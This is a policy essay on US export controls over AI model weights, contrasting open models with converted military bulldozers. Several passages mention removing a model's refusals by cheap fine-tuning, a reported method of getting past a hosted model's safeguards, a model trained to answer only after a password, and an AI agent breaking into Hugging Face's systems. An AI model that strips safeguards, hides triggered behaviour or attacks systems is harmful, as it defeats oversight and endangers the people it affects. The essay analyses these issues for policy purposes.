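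The bureau used the amount of training computation as a stand-in for a model's capability, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Computation is a practical measure because developers decide how much to use before training starts, so they would know early whether a model would need a licence.

The licence requirement applied worldwide. Officials would presume approval for 18 allied countries and denial for the rest. Companies based in the United States or those allied countries could move weights to most places without a licence if they followed set security measures, and could let their foreign employees work with the weights. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. It put no new limits on using a model through a website or other online service, because those users never receive the weights.

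The bureau left out open weights partly because it knew of no open model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also concluded that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks, since small research groups could study safety, small companies could build products such as translation software, and governments could examine the models for themselves. The bureau cited a July 2024 report on open weights by the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

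Open models also limited the control on closed ones, because the entry exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. The exemption makes sense, since there is little reason to steal weights when better ones are free to download. But it made the reach of the American control depend on what foreign companies published. If the rule were in force today, a strong enough release by Moonshot or Zhipu could exempt weaker American closed models from the licence requirement.

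### How much fine-tuning the rule allowed

The entry also exempted models that someone had made by training a published model further. The additional training could use up to $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or 25 per cent of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary, gives the first figure as $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, but the difference hardly matters because fine-tuning normally uses far less than either. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

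$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. ChatBIT's base model had 13 billion weights. If its 100,000 dialogues averaged 500 tokens each, one pass through them took about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly a five-millionth of the allowance. By the same estimate, the fine-tuning attack on the Deep Ignorance models took about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That attack used 305 million tokens, and even Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion weights, would need no more than about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train on that many.

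The rule therefore exempted almost all fine-tuning of open models, including both kinds of weapons fine-tuning. The bureau wanted to protect useful adaptations, and a limit on computation is easy to check. But adapting a model to artillery can take the same number of operations as adapting it to hospital records. The "specially designed" test for bulldozer parts does depend on purpose, but it leads to long arguments about what a designer intended.

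### The rescission and the guidance on chips

No company ever needed a licence under 4E091. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration as saying that the rule had "stifled American innovation". Some allies had also objected that the rule put them in the middle of its three tiers of countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule, but the practical effect was the same. The administration promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that none was in place as of 2026.

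On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on the chips used to train models. It warned that existing end-use controls may require a licence when someone knows that a model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This can apply to three groups:

- A supplier may need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre that will train such a model.
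- A data centre abroad may need one to use advanced American chips it already has for that purpose.
- An American may need one to support the training in other ways, even if no American product is involved.

Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the guidance presumably covers it. Unlike 4E091, the guidance depends on what a model is for. An army's tool for intelligence analysts, such as ChatBIT, comes close to the use the guidance describes, while a model that plans truck repairs for the same army probably does not.

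The guidance has two weaknesses as a control on fine-tuning. It depends on the supplier's knowledge, and a data centre operator may not know what its customers are training. It also works by restricting advanced chips, and fine-tuning a small model takes few of them. Maiwald's team restored the missing knowledge in their largest protein model in less than a day on one chip. Chip controls are a much bigger obstacle to training a leading model from scratch.

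### The June 2026 order and letter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, the same section provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need such a benchmark.

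Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing a licence requirement on two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had launched them on 9 June, according to Cyber Security News. The letter's main sentence, printed in News Times (2026), required a licence to export either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the 2025 rule would have exempted. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

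*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the two sides disagreed about the seriousness of the problem. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Neither side published enough evidence to settle the dispute.

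The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the US government uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The British government has a similar power. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. An ordinary licence application can go to three other departments for review.

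### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the rule on military-intelligence users, which is meant to keep technology from military intelligence in named countries, including China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered every country, so a Canadian law firm, for example, would have needed a licence.

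A company also probably does not export a model by letting a foreigner query it remotely. The bureau said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

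Harvard Law Review makes a related objection about foreigners inside the United States. The regulations treat releasing technology or source code to them as an export to their home country, but a Fable user sees only answers, not weights or source code. Releasing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, does not count as such an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

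The government could reply that a customer can train a rival model by collecting enough answers, a method called distillation. This concern is reasonable when a customer sends millions of carefully chosen questions, but the letter applied equally to customers who asked a single question.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, by which time the government was negotiating with Anthropic. On 26 June the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the government then withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter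 safeguards. The withdrawal may have made the lawsuit moot.

The letter made it harder for companies to refuse requests under the voluntary order. OpenAI had just seen how quickly the government could shut down a rival's models when it agreed to the government's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners. The government approved a wider release in early July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a licensing system in practice. In August the administration completed the detailed framework for these reviews but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models.

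### Why a letter cannot recall downloaded weights

Anthropic ran its models on computers it controlled or rented, so a single letter could make it cut off every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model who received such a letter could at most take down its own page. Copies already downloaded would keep working, as they did after the LLaMA leak.

Published weights are also excluded from the export regulations, so an "is informed" letter cannot require a licence for them. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the same exclusion, since it had made its software widely available. This seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable but could not get a copy of it. The exclusion fits a downloadable model much better. Sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials", so having the Treasury restrict the weights instead of the Commerce Department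 might not help.

Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights of a closed model, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not have affected Fable's ordinary users, since the weights never left the company's servers. An open model's weights do reach users, but the rules do not cover weights that have been published.

The government's best chance to stop an open release is before publication, while only the developer has the weights. It might send the developer a letter then, but the developer could argue that the law lets it publish its own work and that the letter is a prior restraint. A quiet request, like the one to OpenAI, would be much harder to challenge.

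A letter to one company, even if successful, does not restrict other suppliers. Lawfare reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights the day after Anthropic withdrew its models, and advertised access without borders. Lawfare presents the release as a deliberate response. The advertising may have been one, but Zhipu must have trained the model earlier. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that export controls work only on something that "lives in one place", and that this control could gain time at most.

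GLM-5.2 did not fully replace the unavailable models, since it was still months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. The letter therefore denied everyone something of value. Commey compares how quickly attackers and defenders can replace a model that a developer withholds. If skilled attackers find a substitute sooner, the restriction gives them an advantage over defenders, although it may still stop less capable attackers. In June 2026, companies in allied countries lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, while a state intelligence service probably had other options. The French president warned that European governments could not rely on models that might disappear overnight.

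### Chinese models in American companies

Export controls restrict dangerous or valuable technology leaving the country, but in November 2026 two House committees investigated AI models coming in. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the joint report by the committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, on 20 November.

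The report's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes this to the models' low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the leading models'. It also concludes that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.

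The committees compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Companies adopt the models for the same reasons, but they can run a downloaded model on their own computers without any connection to the Chinese developer, and replacing a file is usually easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. The committees' warning about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, since ordinary tests may not reveal everything a model has learned to do.

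American export law is of little help here, because the weights are Chinese, public and already in the United States. The committees instead recommend better tracking of which models companies use, limits on Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and support for American open models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

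More American open models would give companies an alternative to Chinese ones, but foreign armies could download them too. The government appears willing to accept that risk, and an army that already has strong Chinese models would gain little from American ones.

### An American open model for a Chinese client

Suppose an American company publishes a language model that anyone may download. A company in a third country, which is under no special American restrictions, fine-tunes the model for an intelligence unit of the Chinese army. The table shows how current US export rules would probably treat each act.

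| Act | Do the rules reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The American company publishes the weights | No | Published technology and software are largely excluded |
| The foreign company downloads them | No | The same exclusion applies |
| A supplier ships the company advanced American chips | Yes, if it knows the purpose | The May 2025 guidance covers training for military intelligence |
| A data centre abroad rents out chips it already has | Yes, if it knows the purpose | Putting the chips to this use may need a licence |
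| The Chinese unit supplies its own reports as training data | No | The data are not American |
| The company also trains on answers from a hosted American model | Uncertain | Some answers may contain controlled technical information |
| The company's foreign engineers do the fine-tuning | No | The work involves no American person or controlled item |
| An American engineer helps them | Yes, if the engineer knows the purpose | Americans need a licence to support Chinese military intelligence |
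| The company delivers the tuned model from abroad | Probably not | It consists of published weights and foreign work |
| The Chinese unit uses the model | No | Export rules cover transfers and support, not use by a foreign army |

It is uncertain whether the content of a model's answers could violate export rules. Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate technical information that American law already controls, such as code for missile guidance. If so, the answer itself could be an illegal export, regardless of the rules on access to the model. General answers about military history would not raise this problem.

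The model and the bulldozer differ most clearly in delivery. A dealer in the third country who sent a plain D9 to the Chinese army would still have to follow American re-export rules, because the tractor remains a US product. The published model no longer counts as an item under those rules, so the company can pass it on in its original or altered form. The rescinded 2025 rule would not have changed this, because the fine-tuning would have used far too little computation to be covered.

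If the company did the same work in the United States and kept the tuned weights private, the tuned model would be subject to the export regulations, and sending it to Chinese military intelligence would require a licence. Publishing the weights would probably take the model outside the regulations again, unless it contained information that the State Department controls separately.

The controls that apply also depend on the client. For the French army, none of the acts involving chips would normally need a licence, though an American engineer might need State Department approval to help build the model into a weapon. For an ordinary Chinese army unit, the military-intelligence rule might not apply, and the military end-use rule covers only listed items. If the client wanted help with a biological weapon, the controls on chips and American assistance would apply much more broadly, but they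 would still not cover the published base model.

Most of the "yes" answers depend on knowledge, and the foreign company has a strong reason to hide its client. If American officials discovered the project, they could put the company on the Entity List, and suppliers would then need a licence to send it American chips. The company could still download the next American open model, because the Entity List does not apply to published weights.

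## Where a model differs from a machine, and which limits carry over

A D9 bulldozer stays under American re-export rules wherever it goes, but an open model leaves those rules once its developer publishes it. This is partly because a model is a file, which isn't heavy and doesn't wear out as a bulldozer does. Most of the limits that governments have tried on converted bulldozers depend on the machine's weight or its wear.

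The two cases still have a lot in common. The base item is general-purpose, whether it is a tractor for quarries or a model that can summarise any kind of text. The user does the conversion. An Israeli depot fits the armour, and Chinese military researchers fine-tuned ChatBIT. Much of the military value also depends on things the supplier doesn't provide. The Americans got little benefit from their D9s in early 2004 because the crews had no special training, and analysts using an intelligence model need to know when to distrust it. Someone who wants a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill that no model contains.

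| Feature | Converted bulldozer | Fine-tuned open model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each one needs a factory and tonnes of steel | Anyone with the file can copy it for almost nothing |
| Transport | Ship and heavy truck | Internet or a portable drive |
| Spare parts | Belts, filters and tracks wear out | The file does not wear out, though the computers do |
| Visibility of the conversion | Obvious in a photograph | Hidden in the file, partly visible in the answers |
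| Skill needed | Low for steel plate, high for remote control | Low for removing refusals, higher for adding skill, almost none for downloading someone else's version |
| Recall after sale | None, but the supplier can hold back parts and later deliveries | None |
| Substitutes | Chinese excavators, rented machines, explosives | Other open models, mostly Chinese |
| Military character in the object | Clear with armour or gun mounts, absent without them | Rarely clear, before or after fine-tuning |

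### 134 bulldozers and one file

The United States held back 134 D9s in 2024. In working order each weighs 49,988 kg, so together they come to

$$134 \times 49{,}988\ \text{kg} \approx 6{,}700\ \text{tonnes}$$

Caterpillar also gives a shipping weight of 38,271 kg, presumably without some of the attachments, which still brings the total to about 5,100 tonnes. JNS reported that when dozens of D9s reached Haifa in July 2025, it took dozens of trucks to carry them and the other equipment away from the port. Moving a load like that gives a government plenty of time to stop it.

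OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, is a file of 12,109,566,624 bytes in one common format, according to *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026). A byte is 8 bits. At 100 million bits per second, which IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* gives as the US regulator's minimum for broadband, the download takes

$$\frac{12{,}109{,}566{,}624 \times 8}{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 969\ \text{seconds}$$

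or about 16 minutes. The same sum gives the other times below. The slowest column uses the worldwide median speed for the first half of 2026 from SpeedOf.Me's *Internet Speed Reports*, and the size of Kimi K3 comes from Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

| Model | File size | At 33.9 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1,000 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.1 GB | 48 minutes | 16 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
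| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 GB | 4.2 hours | 85 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 4.3 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |

A small model downloads in minutes, but the largest can take four days on an ordinary connection. That is still much shorter than the 2024 hold, and no customs officer checks the file.

The largest models are still hard to run once downloaded. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, while gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. For a very large model, controlling the supply of chips is the closest equivalent to stopping a bulldozer at a port.

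The data needed to convert a model can be even smaller. If someone fine-tunes LLaMA-13B, the base model for ChatBIT, with LoRA, adding the small tables in four places in each of its 40 layers, each place needs about 82,000 numbers. At two bytes a number, the added data takes up about 26 megabytes and can be sent in about two seconds at 100 Mbit/s. By comparison, the armour for 134 D9s weighs nearly 1,900 tonnes, at roughly 14 tonnes a machine.

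Copying probably matters more than speed. An army that wants a second bulldozer has to go back to a supplier, who can refuse, but once it has a model's file, it can make more copies itself, and so can anyone it shares the file with. Commey makes the same distinction between model weights and cheap military drones, which somebody still has to build, deliver and maintain.

### What an inspector can see

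Anyone can tell an armoured D9 from a bare one. Licensing rules and public pressure both depend on the difference being visible. Videos of American bulldozers knocking down homes, for example, were part of the background to the 2024 hold.

A fine-tuned model usually has the same format as its base and nearly the same size. Someone with both files can subtract one from the other and see that the weights changed, but the resulting numbers don't show what the changes were for. Asking the model questions reveals more, but a model that explains artillery well might belong to a historian, and a developer could train a model to answer certain questions only after a password. ChatBIT became publicly known because its developers published a paper about it.

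Models differ from machines only in degree, because an unarmoured excavator looks the same whether it is digging a trench for the Russian army or a drain. Rules based on an object's military character never covered that kind of use, and they would miss most kinds of military use of models.

### Skill, spare parts and recall

Adding rough armour to a bulldozer is easy, but building a system like the Panda is hard. Fine-tuning has a similar range, from removing refusals, which is easy, to adding expert knowledge, which requires the right data. But a finished model is much easier to share than a finished machine. Marvin Heemeyer's work on his home-made armour in Colorado didn't provide anyone else with an armoured bulldozer, whereas one skilled group can publish a derivative model that thousands of unskilled people can use the same day.

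Suppliers kept some influence over machines they had already sold because the machines needed spare parts, though that influence took time to have an effect. A model needs no spare parts, but it does go out of date. OpenAI's gpt-oss was among the better open models in August 2025 and an unlikely choice a year later. A developer that stopped publishing would therefore leave its users with an ageing model, but they would probably switch to another developer's, as a quarry switches to another brand of machine.

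Nobody can recall a delivered bulldozer either. The American hold affected only machines that Israel had not yet received, and the D9s already in Gaza kept working. The hold was possible because armies buy machines in batches over many years, so there is nearly always an undelivered batch. Someone who downloads an open model gets all of it at once, so there is no later delivery to hold.

Both machines and models have substitutes, but users can replace a model faster. Russian buyers had to find, pay for and import Chinese excavators, while a user who loses access to one open model can try another the same day. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open models, most of which are Chinese.

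### Controlling the derivative model or its data

The bulldozer counterpart, rules on armoured cabs, had little effect on Israel, which designs, makes and fits its own armour. Such rules would mainly hinder a buyer without good workshops.

The discouraging record of export controls on converted machines applies almost directly to fine-tuning models for military tasks. Projects such as ChatBIT trained on public text, and the most valuable data are an army's own secret reports. Neither kind of data has to cross a border that a hostile government controls.

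Weapon-making data are different because producing a good collection takes rare and expensive expertise. Keeping such a collection secret, or treating it as controlled technology, could deny an attacker something hard to replace. Either measure would be weaker where the raw data are already public, as many viral protein sequences are.

Sites that host models can take down a dangerous derivative, which makes it harder for casual users to get but doesn't remove existing copies. Regulators may never examine it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification is significant, and Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that removing a model's safeguards takes too little computation to meet that threshold. The American entry 4E091 had the same gap. A rule on bulldozers would be similarly weak if it exempted any armour fitted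 in under a week.

### End-use rules

End-use rules suit the problem of military use well in principle, because they restrict sales based on who the buyer is, so quarries can still buy bulldozers. But the rules depended on the seller knowing the customer, and Caterpillar told Norway's Council on Ethics that it had difficulty tracking machines after delivery.

A published model can be downloaded without a sale, so no seller can ask who the user is or what the model is for. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, "destroying the core of open access". Even the developer of a hosted model may struggle to do this, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it could not sort its users by nationality. Meta's ban on military use was also an end-use rule, but no one could enforce it.

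Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Once a model's weights are published, those are mostly the other things a user needs. An army needs chips, data centres and foreign engineers, while a would-be weapon-maker needs chemicals, biological samples and laboratory equipment, which governments already control. A supplier of these materials and equipment can notice a customer who is vague about the end use, whether the customer's instructions came from a textbook or a fine-tuned model. This is one of the few areas where existing practice carries over nearly unchanged, though it will miss people who can work with ordinary, unlisted materials.

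### Conditions on financing and hosting

The United States' most effective control over the D9 came from selling and paying for it. That control was vulnerable to political change. WorldECR (2025) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio on reversing a "partial arms embargo" that the previous administration had imposed.

Open model weights are free to download, so a government can't restrict their use through conditions on a purchase loan. It can still attach conditions when it pays for fine-tuning, but only its own contractors and allies will seek that money. Armies also try to avoid depending on outsiders who can restrict how they use a system. Commey describes a US national-security memorandum of June 2026 that requires agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling a mission system. American agencies and foreign armies that want this assurance have a good reason to run open weights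 on their own computers.

Controls on hosting are more promising, because someone has to run the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also rescinded the regulation behind 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company counts if its ultimate parent is based in such a country. Officials no longer have to show that the data centre knew what its customer was training, a requirement that weakened the 2025 guidance.

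But the rule covers only "significant" computing, because it aims at the training of advanced models from scratch. ChatBIT's fine-tuning would have been far too small to count. The rule could hamper an army that wanted to run something like Kimi K3 for thousands of staff on rented foreign chips, but it would do almost nothing to stop one person from adapting a small model at home.

Chinese developers may end up with more of this kind of influence than American ones. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes their strategy as giving the weights away and selling the services around them. Customers who rely on those services depend on the supplier much as a D9 owner depends on a dealer.

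### Safeguards before release

A bulldozer has no close counterpart to a model's safeguards. Nobody has designed a tractor that resists being fitted with armour. The nearest case is a feature the maker leaves out, such as Caterpillar's optional remote control, but a buyer can add that later, as Israel did with the Panda kit.

Leaving knowledge out of a model works in a similar way. It is close to hopeless for military tasks such as planning, summarising and translating, because civilian customers want the same abilities and a developer cannot remove them from the army's copy alone. Filtering out military history would inconvenience students more than a general staff, which has its own archives.

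The case for filtering training data is much stronger for biological weapons, because the dangerous material is a small part of what the model learns and few legitimate users need it. Filtering has outlasted other safeguards in tests, but an attacker with the right data can undo it on a small model with little compute, so the protection depends on keeping that data secret. Unlike the other limits, filtering comes with every copy of the model, including copies that reach unknown users.

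People disagree about whether governments should require this. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the voluntary American review exempts open models made by US companies. An article in Tech Policy Press argues against such an exemption, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but saying that developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. That seems right at least for biology, where the safeguards take little away from ordinary users. The exemption leaves out the models for which a check before release matters most, because OpenAI can correct a hosted model after release but cannot correct copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

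### Withholding the base model

Two attempts to withhold ordinary machines caused delays and raised costs. Israel rented machines and used explosives while the United States withheld deliveries, and Russia bought Chinese excavators. There is no good evidence that either army stopped doing what the supplier objected to.

Caterpillar can sell bulldozers to a quarry and refuse to sell them to an army, but a developer that publishes a model makes it available to both. Withholding the model burdens every legitimate user, as the United States would burden D9 buyers by banning all sales to stop one of them.

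If the concern is military, restraint brings little benefit. Just Security argues that ending American open development would not slow China and would push the world's users towards Chinese models. The PLA already requests mostly Chinese models in its purchasing notices, which supports the first claim. If the concern is weapon-making, one developer's restraint could matter a great deal, but only while its model is better than any other available to download.

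### The argument that restriction displaces risk

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues generally against relying on restriction. Most countries lack the computers to train a leading model, so open weights are one of their few ways to get AI they control. If those weights disappear and nothing replaces them, Gomes expects AI use to continue where fewer people can watch it. Some users will turn to informal copies and unapproved tools, others will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others will move to suppliers outside Western regulation.

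The excavator trade fits this argument well. When Western makers left Russia, demand moved to companies that Western governments could not regulate. Gomes's own evidence is less direct. It includes the case of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The first concerns hardware and the second office workers' use of chatbots, so neither shows what happens when a developer decides not to publish a model.

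Gomes also points out that closed models share the fine-tuning problem. In one experiment, researchers broke a model's safety training through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Toh and Jain rightly reply that the company can watch its service and close an account.

Since weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", Gomes would control the chips instead. Future chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, and an international body loosely modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would check the records. But the first rule Gomes proposes covers only training runs above a threshold of computation, and the paper has shown that the most dangerous fine-tuning needs hardly any. A threshold low enough to catch it would require logging the work of every student who adapts a small model. The plan would be more useful for monitoring states that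 train large models.

Gomes accepts that restriction can reduce real risks where capabilities are extreme.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's model divides the people a restriction affects into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal an AI model, copy its answers or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain public software, often have fewer options. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any options and act only if access is easy.

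Each group $i$ finds an adequate substitute at a rate $\lambda_i$, so its average wait is $1/\lambda_i$ years. If the model would give the group a capability worth $q_i$, then releasing it adds, after $t$ years,

$$\Delta C_i = q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

compared with withholding it. The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have been waiting.

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At those rates, after one year a release has added 39 per cent of the model's usefulness to the adversaries and 50 per cent to the defenders. The main result is that withholding gives an advantage in access to whichever side finds substitutes faster.

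For opportunistic attackers $\lambda$ is close to zero, so release adds nearly all the help a model can give. A lone person who wants help with a pathogen may have no substitute, and withholding a model that gave real help would deny that person nearly all of it. Military fine-tuning differs because an army that already runs DeepSeek gains almost nothing from another open model, and withholding one mostly deprives everybody else.

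To compare policies, Commey adds to the calculation the benefits of wide access, the harm from casual misuse and the harm from being unable to take a release back, then tests four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for selected defenders followed by open release in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. With wider ranges of assumptions, controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent. Commey says nobody has measured the inputs, so these percentages are shares of the combinations tested and should not be read as the odds that a policy is best.

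There is some evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the malicious code. The company finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, running on its own computers. This is one incident, and it concerns computer security, where the skills needed to find a flaw also help to fix it. Unrestricted models would probably help defenders less in biology, since explaining how to grow a pathogen does not produce a vaccine.

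### The value of being able to wait

A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but publication is irreversible, or as Özcan and colleagues put it, has "no undo button". Toh and Jain note that a host, unlike a publisher, can watch for abuse, limit or revoke access, update the safeguards and retire the model. They add that testing the original reveals little about its derivatives, so even a careful decision to publish relies on evidence about a different model from the one people will use.

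This is the best answer to both Gomes and Commey, and the bulldozer record strengthens it, because a government that regretted a D9 sale could stop the next batch. Commey's model treats the problem as a one-time loss from release, and if that loss is large enough, controlled access is the better policy however quickly adversaries find substitutes. Someone who takes a small chance of an engineered epidemic seriously will choose a high figure, and nothing in the model rules that out.

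Delay can also buy time for defence, provided that defenders get the model early and finish their preparations before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy protection at rate $\mu$ and the head start lasts $\tau$ years, the chance of this is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

where $\lambda_S$ is the adversaries' rate. Commey sets $\mu$ at 2.5, an average of about five months. A one-year head start then works about 70 per cent of the time and a six-month one about 60 per cent. Eleven days, the gap between Kimi K3's announcement and the release of its weights, would give about 7 per cent.

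Those rates suit software, where a defender can write and install a patch in months. Vaccines and better screening of laboratory orders are likely to take longer, so a delay meant to protect against biological misuse would have to last longer too. Other developers with equally capable models would have to hold them back for just as long.
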